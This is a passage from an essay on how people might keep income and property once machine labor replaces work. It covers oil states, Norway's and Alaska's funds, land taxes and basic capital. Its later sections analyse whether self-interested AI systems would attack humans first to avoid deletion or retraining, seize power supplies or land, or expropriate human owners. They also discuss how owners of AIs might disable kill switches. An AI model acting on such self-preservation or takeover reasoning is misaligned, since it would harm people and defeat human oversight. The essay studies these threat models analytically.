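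Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appears only after about 1980. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalized the industry and began collecting the money themselves. This explanation fits the theory well, since oil should free a government from its taxpayers only if the government gets the income. But Ross and Andersen chose the dividing line after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results, and it leaves only a few decades of data.

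Oil has also done more to keep dictators in power than to bring down established democracies. This is mildly reassuring for people who already live in a democracy, but even in oil-rich democracies most people earn their living by working, and machine labor could end that.

In *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse*, Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün (2016) distinguish economies in which people normally earn their income in the market from those in which people belong to groups that compete for government money. They suggest that market incomes protect a country from the effects of oil. If they are right, abundant machine labor could remove that protection, even where institutions are old and strong.

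### Why some oil states are generous

Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had the same autocratic ruler for decades. But the two rulers treated their people very differently, as Eibl and Hertog describe in *From rents to welfare*.

| | Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 2010 |
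|---|---|---|
| Oman | 159 | 9 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 263 | 109 |

Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that Oman's ruler was afraid of the rebels who had been fighting in the southern province of Dhofar since the 1960s. According to BTI's *Country Report 2026* (2026), Sultan Qaboos put part of the oil income into schools, health care and farming, which helped neutralize threats to his rule. Eibl and Hertog found the same pattern when they compared many oil-rich and oil-poor countries. Rebellions led to better welfare only in oil-rich countries, and only when the rebels wanted to take over the central government rather than break away.

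Some writers on AI overstate how badly oil states treat their people. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths in Oman.

In *Intelligence Curse*, an essay series named for the AI version of the problem, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine accept that fear of revolt made Oman generous, but they do not think people could rely on that fear again. A ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once it passes, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt nearly hopeless. They put more hope in trustworthy institutions and in keeping people economically useful.

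### Citizens and foreign workers in the Gulf

The small Gulf monarchies resemble an automated economy in that their citizens live partly on oil income while other people do most of the work. Foreigners make up about nine in ten residents of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and about two-thirds of Kuwait's. Most Kuwaitis with a job work for the government, which pays them well and hires more of them than it needs.

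Being needed for work is neither enough to protect people nor always necessary. Oil states need foreign workers, but these workers lack good pay and political rights. Their right to stay usually depends on an employer, and very few can ever become citizens. The government can treat them badly because it can easily replace them. Citizens live well because they belong to a small group with a recognized claim on the oil and family ties to the people in power.

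But people lose the claim if they lose their citizenship. In May 2024 Kuwait's ruler dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. The government has since revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it through marriage. A country that shares a fixed income among its citizens has a reason to keep their number small, because each person it excludes leaves more for the rest.

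Oil income also does not protect a country from invasion. In August 1990, Iraq's army, which was many times larger than Kuwait's, overran Kuwait in about two days. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqis out the following February, and Kuwait paid the United States about $16 billion toward the cost.

Kuwait could pay because it had invested around $100 billion abroad. When Iraq invaded, the United States and Britain froze these assets to keep Iraq from taking them, and continued to recognize the exiled government as their owner. The Kuwaitis kept their investments after losing their oil fields because the investments were in countries that Iraq did not control. They recovered the oil fields because stronger countries did not want Iraq to have them.

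Outside protectors have their own interests. Qatar hosts the largest American military base in the Middle East, but in September 2025 Israel, another American ally, bombed a meeting of Hamas officials in Qatar's capital. President Trump then signed an order promising to treat any attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States, but a later president could cancel it unilaterally.

### Alaska's dividend and Norway's fund

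Alaska and Norway have shared oil income for decades without depending on a ruler's fear of revolt. In both, public institutions came before the oil. Alaska's constitution, in force since statehood in 1959, requires the state to manage its resources for the benefit of its people. Companies found the giant Prudhoe Bay oil field in 1968. Norway had held elections since 1814 and had given all adults the vote by 1913, and it struck oil in 1969. Ajili and HasaniChenar argue that this is why oil did not destroy Norwegian democracy, while Saudi Arabia, which was not already democratic, used its oil income for repression. Norway also had a varied economy, with resource exports equal to 14 percent of GDP in 1970, compared with 89 percent in Oman.

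Alaskans voted in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a permanent fund. The state abolished its income tax in 1980 and in 1982 began paying every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. A 1982 law set a formula for the dividend based on the fund's recent earnings. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature could decide each year how much to pay. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, about a quarter of what the formula would have given. After inflation, it was worth less than a third of the first dividend, also $1,000.

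Alaska's voters could have stopped this, but they also wanted schools and roads, and few wanted the income tax back. So the dividend had to compete with the rest of the budget. The same could happen to a dividend from AI or land, even in a democracy where nobody wants to harm the people who live on it.

Norway takes 78 percent of oil companies' profits in tax. It also owns part of many oil fields and puts its oil income into a fund that invests only abroad. At the end of 2025 the fund was worth about 21 trillion kroner, or $2 trillion, which is more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Under its guideline, the government spends about 3 percent of the fund's value a year, which is the return it expects after inflation. That comes to about $11,000 per person.

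Norwegians receive this money as public services instead of cash, and it pays for about a quarter of government spending. They still pay high taxes on their wages, so their government needs them to work. Norway therefore cannot show whether a democracy would keep sharing the money if its citizens no longer paid for the rest of government spending.

The fund also turns oil, which will run out, into small stakes in thousands of companies around the world. This reduces the dilution that hurt landed families, because the fund's wealth grows along with the companies it owns. It still misses some of the growth of new companies that are not yet publicly traded.

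### Why a land tax does not shrink the supply of land

Norway could pay for its fund with a very high tax on oil companies because they could not move the oil. Land cannot be moved either, and Henry George proposed taxing away nearly all the rent on it.

A tax on machines discourages people from building them. Suppose a machine costs 100 and investors want at least 10 a year from it. If the government takes half of what machines earn, investors will stop building until machines are scarce enough to earn 20 a year. Everyone who uses machines then pays more, and the economy produces less.

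Suppose a plot of land rents for 100 and the government takes 50. The owner would like to raise the rent, but the tenant was already paying as much as the plot was worth. Leaving the plot empty would earn nothing, so the owner still rents it out for 100 and keeps 50.

The whole cost falls on whoever owns the land when the government announces the tax. If buyers want a return of 5 percent a year, the plot sells for 2,000 before the tax and 1,000 afterwards. A later buyer pays the lower price and loses nothing, but someone who had just bought the plot with a loan of 1,500 would owe more than it was worth.

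Machine owners can also move their capital abroad, and Trammell and Patel expect this to get easier. Most equipment wears out within a decade or two, so investors can move by building the replacements in another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, at a return of 5 percent it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the capital as the one that raised taxes. At a return of 100 percent, which fast-growing robot factories might earn, it takes a year. A shortage of skilled workers in many places slows such moves today, but robot factories would not need them.

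Korinek and Stiglitz show that, with a land tax, machine labor could leave everyone better off. Machine labor raises total output, but some of the gain goes to landowners who did nothing to earn it. The government can tax this windfall and compensate workers without shrinking the economy.

In the earlier example, where labor and capital grow 1,000-fold, an elasticity of one means that total human wages fall from 60 to 30 and total rent rises from 10 to 5,010. A tax of 30 on rent would restore the workers' income, but they could no longer afford the same land. If they used to rent a tenth of the land for 1, they had 59 left for everything else. That land now costs 501, so they would need 560, or 530 more than they earn. A tax of 530 would take about 11 percent of the rent and leave landowners with 4,480, compared with 10 before.

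The landowners would be much richer than before even after paying the tax, and they would have plenty of money to fight it.

### How much a land tax could pay

No government can collect more from land than the land earns, because nobody would want to own a plot that cost more in tax than it brought in. With natural resources at about 5 percent of world income, leaving out urban land, a tax on their entire rent could pay each person only a twentieth of today's average income. The payment would grow with the economy:

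payment per person = resource share × growth in output × today's average income

This assumes that the population stays the same. The table gives the payment as a multiple of today's average income.

| Size of the economy | Resource share 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 10 times larger | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 times larger | 1 | 5 | 10 |

If the tax raised 5 percent of total income, the economy would have to grow 20-fold before the tax could pay everyone today's average income. That would take about 100 years at 3 percent growth a year, or 11 to 12 years at 30 percent. If wages collapsed early in that period, people would need some other income until then.

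The size of the payment also depends on whether the average is global or national. World output was roughly $14,000 per person in 2025, so half the global average would be about $7,000 a year. That is far more than the world's poorest people live on now, but less than half the US poverty line for someone living alone. No existing government could make the whole world share, and sharing only within each country would leave very little for people in countries without much valuable land or oil.

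Food and housing could become more expensive even while most goods became cheaper. If necessities now cost half of the average income and their price rose 20-fold, they would cost ten times today's average income. At a 5 percent share in an economy 100 times larger, the tax would pay five times today's average income, enough to cover half of that cost.

If higher land rents were the cause, though, the tax would also raise more money. When a government collects all the rent and divides it equally, each person receives the rent on an average portion of land, however high rents go. Someone who uses an average portion breaks even, and someone who uses less has money left over. The world has more than half a hectare of cropland and pasture per person, which is enough to feed someone. An equal share of all land rent would therefore work much like the permanent right to scarce resources that Korinek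 and Stiglitz propose.

In practice, the tax could take only part of the rent, which would weaken this protection. Assessors cannot measure land values exactly, and at a 100 percent rate any overestimate would make the owner lose money. Each person's share would also shrink if the population grew.

Taxing city land could raise the maximum. Trammell and Patel point out that a government can tax this land heavily because its value comes from having many people in one place, and those people cannot easily arrange to move together. They think the land under business parks could have a similar value in an automated economy. But if factories could move freely, the maximum would fall back to about 5 percent.

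The tax could also force people out of their homes. Suppose land rent averages 5 a year per person, and a retired couple's house stands on a plot that would rent for 20. Under a full land tax, they would pay 20 and receive 5 each from the shared revenue, so they would need another 10. If they had to sell, buyers would pay for the building but almost nothing for the land, because the new owner would owe the same tax. Owning their home would no longer protect the couple from rising land rents, since they would in effect be renting the land from the government.

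Governments could let such owners put off the tax until they sell or die, as some US states already do with property tax for older people. They could also exempt a small plot for each person. Both measures reduce the money available for everyone else, at least for a time, but ignoring the problem can reduce it more. In 1978, after rising house prices had pushed up tax bills, California's voters approved strict limits on property taxes that still apply.

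### Income or ownership

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed in 2021 that the United States tax large companies and land. Each year, the companies would hand over shares worth 2.5 percent of their value, and landowners would pay 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. Every adult would receive an equal share of the proceeds, which Altman estimated would reach about $13,500 a year within a decade. To prevent people from selling or borrowing against their future payments, courts would refuse to enforce such deals.

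A 2.5 percent tax on land prices takes much more than 2.5 percent of the rent. If buyers want a return of 5 percent after tax, a plot that rents for 100 will sell for 100/0.075, or 1,333. The yearly tax is then 33, a third of the rent. Even so, Altman's plan would take much less of the rent than George wanted, and it relies on company shares for much of the money.

Growiec and colleagues compare a wide range of such proposals and favor "universal basic capital," which gives each person a stake in the economy's machines and companies. A stake in companies grows without government action, while a cash payment falls behind unless the government keeps raising it, and rich owners would lobby against every increase. They stress that people must not be able to sell their stakes or accumulate other people's.

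They expect a tax on land or energy to reduce inequality less reliably than a tax on capital. This is their judgment rather than a result of their model, which contains no land. They see a practical advantage in taxing energy, because meters already record how much electricity a data center uses. They expect a tax on AI software to lose its value over time, because software will become abundant and its share of income will shrink.

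Trammell and Ho arrange the main proposals by how much control they would give ordinary people over the capital that produces the income.

| Proposal | Who owns the capital | What people control |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts from the rich | Private owners | Nothing |
| Basic income | Private owners | Their votes on taxes and laws |
| Public fund | The government | Their votes on how it uses its shares |
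| Basic capital | Each citizen | Their own shares and shareholder votes |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Each citizen | Also a device that can shut down some of the machines |

A public fund can keep receiving dividends from a company that moves abroad, whereas a government that only taxes the company may lose the income. Citizens with their own shares would not depend on the government to pass the dividends on. But small investors earn lower returns than large ones, and some would choose badly, so a large fund could do better on their behalf.

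People could instead receive cash and buy shares if they wanted to. Trammell and Ho think there may still be a case for handing out ownership directly, because concentrated ownership could endanger everyone. If a few people owned most of the world's self-copying drones, their neighbors would be at risk no matter how much cash those neighbors received. Someone choosing between a holiday and a few shares would probably not consider this danger.

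### Power without work

All these schemes need a government that is willing to collect the money and able to pass it on. Trammell and Patel think people could keep control of such a government after their work had lost its value. They think real power can come from being able to destroy production as well as from being necessary for it, so a worker who can no longer strike might still cause enough disruption to demand a say. People started going to the gym when the physical work that had kept them fit disappeared, and Trammell and Patel suggest a society could likewise create new ways for ordinary people to hold power.

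The kill switches are one such idea, and Trammell and Ho admit that getting them wrong would be very dangerous. If each of the world's 8 billion people could shut down an important piece of infrastructure and only one in a million wanted to cause a disaster, that would still be 8,000 people. A switch that worked only when thousands of people pressed it together would be safer, and more like a strike. But the people whose machines it could stop would have a strong reason to disable it, and the best AI systems to help them.

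Kulveit and colleagues expect police forces with advanced AI to predict unrest and stop it before it pressures the government. If they are right, people could lose their power to disrupt around the same time as their power to strike.

Jan Kulveit makes a more basic objection in *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, a February 2026 essay that criticizes Trammell and Patel's work by name. Ownership is usually an entry in a database that a government or company runs, and it means something only while someone can and will enforce it. Economists who assume secure property are therefore assuming a particular kind of government without describing it. Kulveit says the writer Zvi Mowshowitz independently made most of the same criticisms.

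Kulveit gives the example of a forecast that depends on ten such assumptions. If each has a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten are right only 0.6 percent of the time. This exaggerates the problem, because the assumptions are related and a single mistake need not ruin the forecast. A country with a working democracy, for example, is also more likely to have secure property and to collect its taxes. But the objection applies directly to taxes and dividends, since both depend on a government that can make the richest owners pay.

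If ordinary people lost all their leverage, redistribution would become a form of charity, whatever its legal name. It could cost relatively little. In an economy 100 times larger than today's, paying everyone today's average income would take only 1 percent of output. A government would need to care only a little about its people to spend that much, but it might not. Equatorial Guinea's rulers could have cut child deaths with a small part of their oil income, and for decades they did very little.

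## Whether AI systems would have reason to respect human property

People would not have to rely on the charity of more powerful AI systems if those systems had selfish reasons to leave human property alone. Economists who study conflict imagine a world without police or courts, where anyone can either produce things or take them from others. Property is secure there when taking it would leave the taker worse off. Several writers have applied this reasoning to AI systems that pursue their own goals, and they disagree about whether self-interest would stop such systems from taking the property of people who no longer do useful work.

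### What the weaker side can keep by force

Herschel Grossman and Minseong Kim showed in *Swords or Plowshares?* (1995) that property can be completely safe without law if defending it takes few enough resources. In a simple version of their model, an owner devotes resources D to defense, an attacker devotes A to attack, and the owner keeps a share D/(D + θA) of the property, where θ is the effectiveness of attack relative to defense.

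Suppose the property is worth 100 and the owner spends 10 on defending it. If θ is 0.1, an attacker who spends 1 takes slightly less than 1, and so loses more than it gains. If θ is 1, an attacker who spends 1 takes about 9, and the owner would have to spend 100, the property's full value, to prevent the attack.

Jack Hirshleifer used a similar formula for a fight over everything that two sides produce:

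first side's share = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the two sides' fighting strengths, and m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. m is low where a weak side can hold out for years in mountains or cities, and high where a small advantage wins almost everything.

| m | Share kept against an opponent 10 times stronger | Against one 100 times stronger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 9% |
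| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The weaker side in a conflict often does better than its resources suggest, which Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Suppose one side has 100 units of resources, the other has 50, and m is 1. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting, and they fight over their combined output. The poorer side has more reason to fight because most of the output comes from the other side. When both choose their best strategy, each spends 37.5 units on fighting, leaving a total of 75 units for production, and each gets half of the output.

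The paradox weakens when the poorer side runs out of resources to fight with, which happens in this example when the gap exceeds three to one. It disappears when m is high enough. When m is 10, the side with 50 units gets only about 15 percent of the output.

It also depends on each unit of fighting effort being equally effective for both sides. Suppose a side with 10 units faces one with 1,000, and m is 1. The weak side puts everything into fighting and gets about 10 percent of the output, because the strong side would rather produce than fight. If each unit the strong side spends on fighting is 100 times as effective, the weak side's share drops to 1 percent.

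Stergios Skaperdas (1992) found that, other things being equal, the side that is less useful in production has more power, because it gives up less by arming. People whose work had lost its value would therefore sacrifice little by preparing to fight. But they would need weapons that worked against AI systems. Also, in the models the weaker side survives to fight over the next harvest, whereas an AI system might try to win permanently. Nobody has measured m or θ for a conflict between people and AI systems.

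### Trade as a reason for peace

The most detailed game-theoretic treatment of the AI case is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. It starts from current law, under which an AI system is property. Its owner can delete or retrain it at any time, and the police would help the owner if it resisted. An AI system with goals of its own would expect to be deleted or retrained, so it would have little to lose by attacking first. The table gives the paper's illustrative payoffs.

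| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AIs attack, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AIs hold back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans in both cases, and the same is true for the AIs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both held back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AIs for attacking would not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down.

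Giving AIs a right not to be harmed would not reliably help either. Salib and Goldstein suppose that humans go on exploiting AIs but give up some of the 5,000 this yields to treat them better. The AIs would rather fight unless they got more than 1,000, and humans would rather stop exploiting the AIs unless they kept more than 3,000. Both conditions can be met if exploitation yields 5,000, but not if it yields only 3,999. AIs would also have reason to doubt a promise not to harm them, because humans would be poorer each time they kept it.

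Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts could then enforce millions of small deals between humans and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. They could not enforce a contract in which the two sides agreed not to destroy each other, because no court would be left after a breach. If each small deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth more than the 5,000 either side could get by attacking. Each side then does best to keep the peace unless it expects the other to attack, in which case attacking is still its best choice. Salib and Goldstein therefore also value legal rights as a public signal that humans intend to cooperate.

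The calculation treats a deal in the distant future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of deals required, but it can also make the argument fail. If each deal is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001, or 3,000. For the argument to hold, the discount has to be below 0.06 percent per deal. If the two sides trade every day, this limit is easy to meet because it allows a discount of about 20 percent a year. It is much harder to meet if they make one large deal a year. A risk that trade will end has the same effect as a discount, so AIs that expected human work to become useless soon would have less reason to keep the peace now.

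Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if people have nothing to sell. They rely on comparative advantage, so their argument has the same limits as Smith's. An AI system short of chips might hire people to look after its servers and pay them in energy, but a system short of energy would do better to take the world's power supply and, in their words, "let humans starve in the dark."

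Landowners have an even weaker position in this model than workers do. Killing a worker destroys the worker's future output, but a field remains after its owner is removed, so an AI system that seized it would get the same harvest without paying rent. Salib and Goldstein observe that trade in resources alone could keep the peace only until the resources had changed hands. A lease would legally delay that transfer, but it would give an AI tenant nothing it couldn't get by seizing the land.

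Owners would still have some protection because war destroys resources. In an example that Salib and Goldstein adapt from the study of human wars, a fight destroys 20 percent of all resources, the winner takes the rest, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect an average of 40 percent of the original resources from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gave them more than that.

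The same arithmetic applies to people who are almost certain to lose. If they had a 1 percent chance of winning and the war still destroyed 20 percent of resources, the AIs could expect 79.2 percent from fighting, so they would accept a settlement that left people as much as 20.8 percent. If the war destroyed only 0.1 percent, they would leave people at most 1.1 percent. How much weak owners could keep depends far more on the damage they could do than on their chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible system that would destroy resources automatically if AIs took over, though it would also endanger its builders.

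A settlement is also hard to keep when one side is growing stronger. Humans who expected AIs to become much more powerful might attack while they still could. For this reason, Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to improve or copy themselves freely.

Their evidence that trade promotes peace comes from studies of people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, giving Israelis the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks made them more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, the two sides had similar abilities and could expect to remain useful to each other.

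### When a superintelligence would tax instead of steal

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) asks what happens when people can no longer defend themselves at all. Thompson imagines an AI system that wants zinc, which people own, and cares nothing for human welfare. Thompson makes the human position worse in each of four cases.

| Situation | What the AI does | Condition |
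|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft | Trades | Punishing costs people less than tolerating the theft |
| Too strong to punish, but people can flee to rival AIs | Takes a little | The AI is patient enough |
| No rivals and no escape | Taxes people | The AI is patient enough |
| Only one chance to take anything | Pays in advance | The AI is patient enough to wait for delivery |

In the third case, the AI can take everything now, but people will then produce less in future. Let S be what it gets from taking everything the first time, s what it gets in each later period after doing so, and T what it gets each period by taxing. If δ is the value it puts on income one period later, as a fraction of the same income now, it prefers to tax when

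δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. Taxing gives the AI 60 less now and 30 more in every later period, so it will tax if δ is at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. The same inequality applies in the second case, where people would flee instead of producing less.

In the fourth case, people refuse to produce more than they need to survive. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it pays people in advance and collects the zinc later. If it is too impatient to wait, it ignores them and they live at subsistence. Thompson bases this case on a model of bandits in precolonial west central Africa. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI is impatient.

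But all the cases with an overpowering AI assume that people keep producing something it wants. Thompson also relies on comparative advantage to support this assumption. If the property is land that machines can farm, seizing it does not reduce the next harvest. The AI gets 100 in every period if it takes everything and 40 if it taxes, so taxing is worse however patient the AI is. Landowners cannot refuse to produce either, because the land already exists.

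Even where the model works, it guarantees people little. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient slave owner would feed and educate slaves and give them medical care if that raised their output.

### Fear of being next

Assadi's argument is the only one of the three meant to protect owners whom nobody needs. Assadi uses the example of Alaska, whose wealth is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the Constitution and take that wealth, and Alaska could not defeat them. Assadi thinks they refrain mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next and stop working and investing. AIs that owned property would face the same risk if they took everything from humans.

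On AXRP, Filan objected that useful AIs could agree to dispossess whoever had become useless. Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. Suppose the weakest of three kinds of AI does simple jobs. These AIs own savings and expect better models to replace them one day, so a rule that idle owners lose their property threatens them as well. The rule could also hurt the best AIs, which would never become obsolete, because they might have to pay the weaker ones more to keep working. Filan pointed out that the best AIs could instead kill the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first, and that simple jobs might always call for small, cheap models.

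A short calculation makes Assadi's argument easier to test. Let h be the human share of all wealth, and let λ be the fraction of total wealth permanently lost because property has become less secure. Before taking anything, AIs have a share 1 − h of the original total. Afterwards they have everything that is left, which is 1 − λ. Ignoring the cost of the fight, taking human property pays only if

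h > λ

If seizing human property permanently reduced total wealth by 5 percent, AIs would gain from it if humans owned 30 percent of wealth but lose if humans owned only 1 percent. AIs may therefore have less to gain from seizure over time, since Assadi expects them to eventually own most property by earning more and investing it. Even a slight slowdown in growth could outweigh the gain from taking a small share. Suppose investors discount future income at a rate 5 percentage points above the economy's growth rate. If growth falls permanently by a tenth of a point, total wealth falls by about 2 percent, because 5/5.1 is 0.98.

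People who hope to live on rent therefore face a trade-off, because the larger their share of income, the more AIs would gain by taking it. In the earlier example of 1,000-fold growth, land's share of income was 99 percent when land was hard to replace and 0.35 percent when it was easy to replace. If land were hard to replace, human landowners would receive almost all income, and no plausible λ would protect them. If it were easy to replace, they would still be much richer than before, and taking their income would add very little to what AIs already had.

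The calculation also treats AIs as a single group. Suppose a faction owns a share a of all wealth and takes everything humans have. It bears only its own part of the loss, so it gains whenever h is greater than aλ/(1 − λ). If a is 10 percent and λ is 5 percent, the theft is profitable even if the human share is only just over half a percent. American settlers and their supporters similarly gained land while other taxpayers paid for the wars. Assadi thinks other AIs might police such factions to protect the system.

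Filan worried that policing might fail at least once. If 200 independent AIs each had a 0.5 percent chance of attempting expropriation, the chance that at least one would try would be about 63 percent. A successful attempt could weaken the rule against expropriation for everyone else, and Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible.

The size of λ is the weakest part of the argument. Assadi cites Soviet Russia, where the government confiscated factories and grain after 1917. By the figures Assadi gave on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. But Russia was also in a civil war, and the government was taking property from people who were working. Taking land from idle owners can do much less damage. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan forced landlords to give up much of their land at low prices after the Second World War, and all three economies then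 grew quickly.

### Whether AIs could draw the line at people

Assadi's argument also requires AIs to treat the dispossession of humans as a warning to themselves. λ is then the chance that they do so multiplied by the share of wealth that would be lost as a result. If insecure property would destroy half of all wealth and the chance is 10 percent, λ is 5 percent. If the chance is one in a thousand, λ is 0.05 percent, and AIs would gain by taking the property of even those who own a tenth of a percent of all wealth.

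Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think AIs are very unlikely to respect human property. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares humans to hens. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from a hen concludes that the farmer steals from people. AIs could likewise take human property while respecting one another's.

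They also compare human ownership to a city that legally belongs to mice, which make decisions by running across a board with options written on it. Nobody could say when or how the city's people would take over, but it would be surprising if the mice still held power years later. Kulveit, Mowshowitz and the essay *On Owning Galaxies* raise related doubts about forecasts in which people keep their property long after they stop being useful.

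Assadi replies that people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. People can understand contracts, and would have taken part in the same property system as AIs from the start. A person selling ice cream on a beach may understand nothing about how Amazon is organized, but Amazon does not take the ice cream. However, the seller has a vote and is protected by police whom Amazon does not control, which weakens the comparison.

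On AXRP, Filan tested the argument by asking why people eat pigs. If the fear of being next were strong, people who expected more powerful AIs might spare animals to set a good example. Assadi granted that this has not happened, but said that most people have never considered the idea and that animals do not respect one another's lives either. Filan added that vegetarians are a minority even among people who work on AI risk. This evidence is slight and informal, but it suggests that expecting a stronger power to arrive does not by itself make people kinder to weaker beings.

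Better coordination could also remove the fear. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, AIs might inspect one another's minds to check for honesty, or jointly build a new AI to represent them all. They would then not have to guess how they would treat each other from how they treat humans. Assadi doubts that this would work perfectly, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside, and one party could hide a back door in a jointly built AI. But the replies don't depend on perfect coordination, since it would be enough for AIs to trust one another about their own property while agreeing that human property was an exception.

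A single AI that dominated the world would have no one to reassure by respecting human property. Assadi accepts that property rights would not help people in that case. Assadi puts the chance of a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI software at 5 to 10 percent. Assadi gives roughly the same chance of a catastrophe such as human extinction if AIs receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to tell whether one AI or many would emerge, and they count several AIs working toward the same end as one. By that definition, a world with millions of AI systems might still be dominated by a single owner.

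*Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, gave an early version of the case for relying on shared rules. He compared a future full of capable robots to a country where one might retire. A retiree has no skills to sell and cares mainly that the locals obey the law and leave visitors' property alone. If robots used the same law among themselves as with people, they would harm their own interests by breaking it. Patel has similarly argued for giving AIs a stake in the existing order, so that they would lose something by overturning it. Both proposals depend on AIs continuing to need a law that also covers humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that they would.

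### Taking property by lawful means

AIs could legally take most of what people own by changing the law themselves or persuading a government to change it. Britain's Parliament bought out the country's coal owners and India abolished the payments to its princes, and neither act frightened factory owners into closing. An AI that kept its wealth in computer chips would likewise have little reason to fear a tax on all owners of unimproved land.

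A land tax does not shrink the supply of land, so it would be a good way to support people without wages, but it could also dispossess landowners with little economic loss. Suppose people own 1 percent of all wealth, and seizing it openly would cost AIs 5 percent of all wealth, more than they would gain. A tax that gradually took nine-tenths of what people own would bring in 0.9 percent and might do almost no damage to confidence in property rights.

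Salib and Goldstein consider the opposite danger, in which human governments tax AIs so heavily that their rights become worthless. They think governments would hold back, as they do with foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, because very high taxes would drive away useful trade. That reasoning applies to those who produce something and can leave, and much less to landowners.

Assadi thinks people might keep only part of their property if they denied AIs all rights and a war followed. Losing nine-tenths of a much larger fortune would still leave many owners better off than they are now, but people with small holdings or none would have too little to live on.

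### AI systems that obey and AI systems that act for themselves

All of these arguments concern AI systems that want things for themselves. An AI that reliably does what its owner asks would have no interest of its own in taking a neighbor's land, so the threat would come from other people. Salib and Goldstein point out that if two rival groups each had an obedient AI, the AIs would be in conflict because their owners were. A person with the strongest AIs would face the same calculation that Assadi describes for AIs, and might find it easy to take land from people who could neither fight back nor go on strike.

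AIs might not stay obedient either. Assadi expects the first advanced AIs to be fairly easy to align, or train to want what their makers intend, but thinks later generations could drift away from those goals as people copy and modify the AIs. Property rights would then be a backup. They might also encourage companies to make AIs more trustworthy, because a company could recover its costs only from an AI that chose to hand over its wages. Filan replied that anyone able to train such an AI could probably train it to respect people directly.

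Even if giving AIs property worked, human owners would lose income because they could no longer own the AIs or collect their earnings. They would have to rely on land, companies and other assets. In Korinek's model, the same land supported nearly a third fewer people when machines owned half of it.

Korinek therefore sees AI ownership as a main danger to people, while Assadi sees it as a source of safety, because they start from different assumptions. In Korinek's example, owners keep whatever they do not sell or lose, and the question is how much income is left for people. Assadi assumes the human share will shrink and asks whether anyone would steal what remains of it. Korinek, Assadi, Salib, Goldstein and Thompson have not tested their reasoning on AI systems that own property and could take more by force, because no such systems exist.
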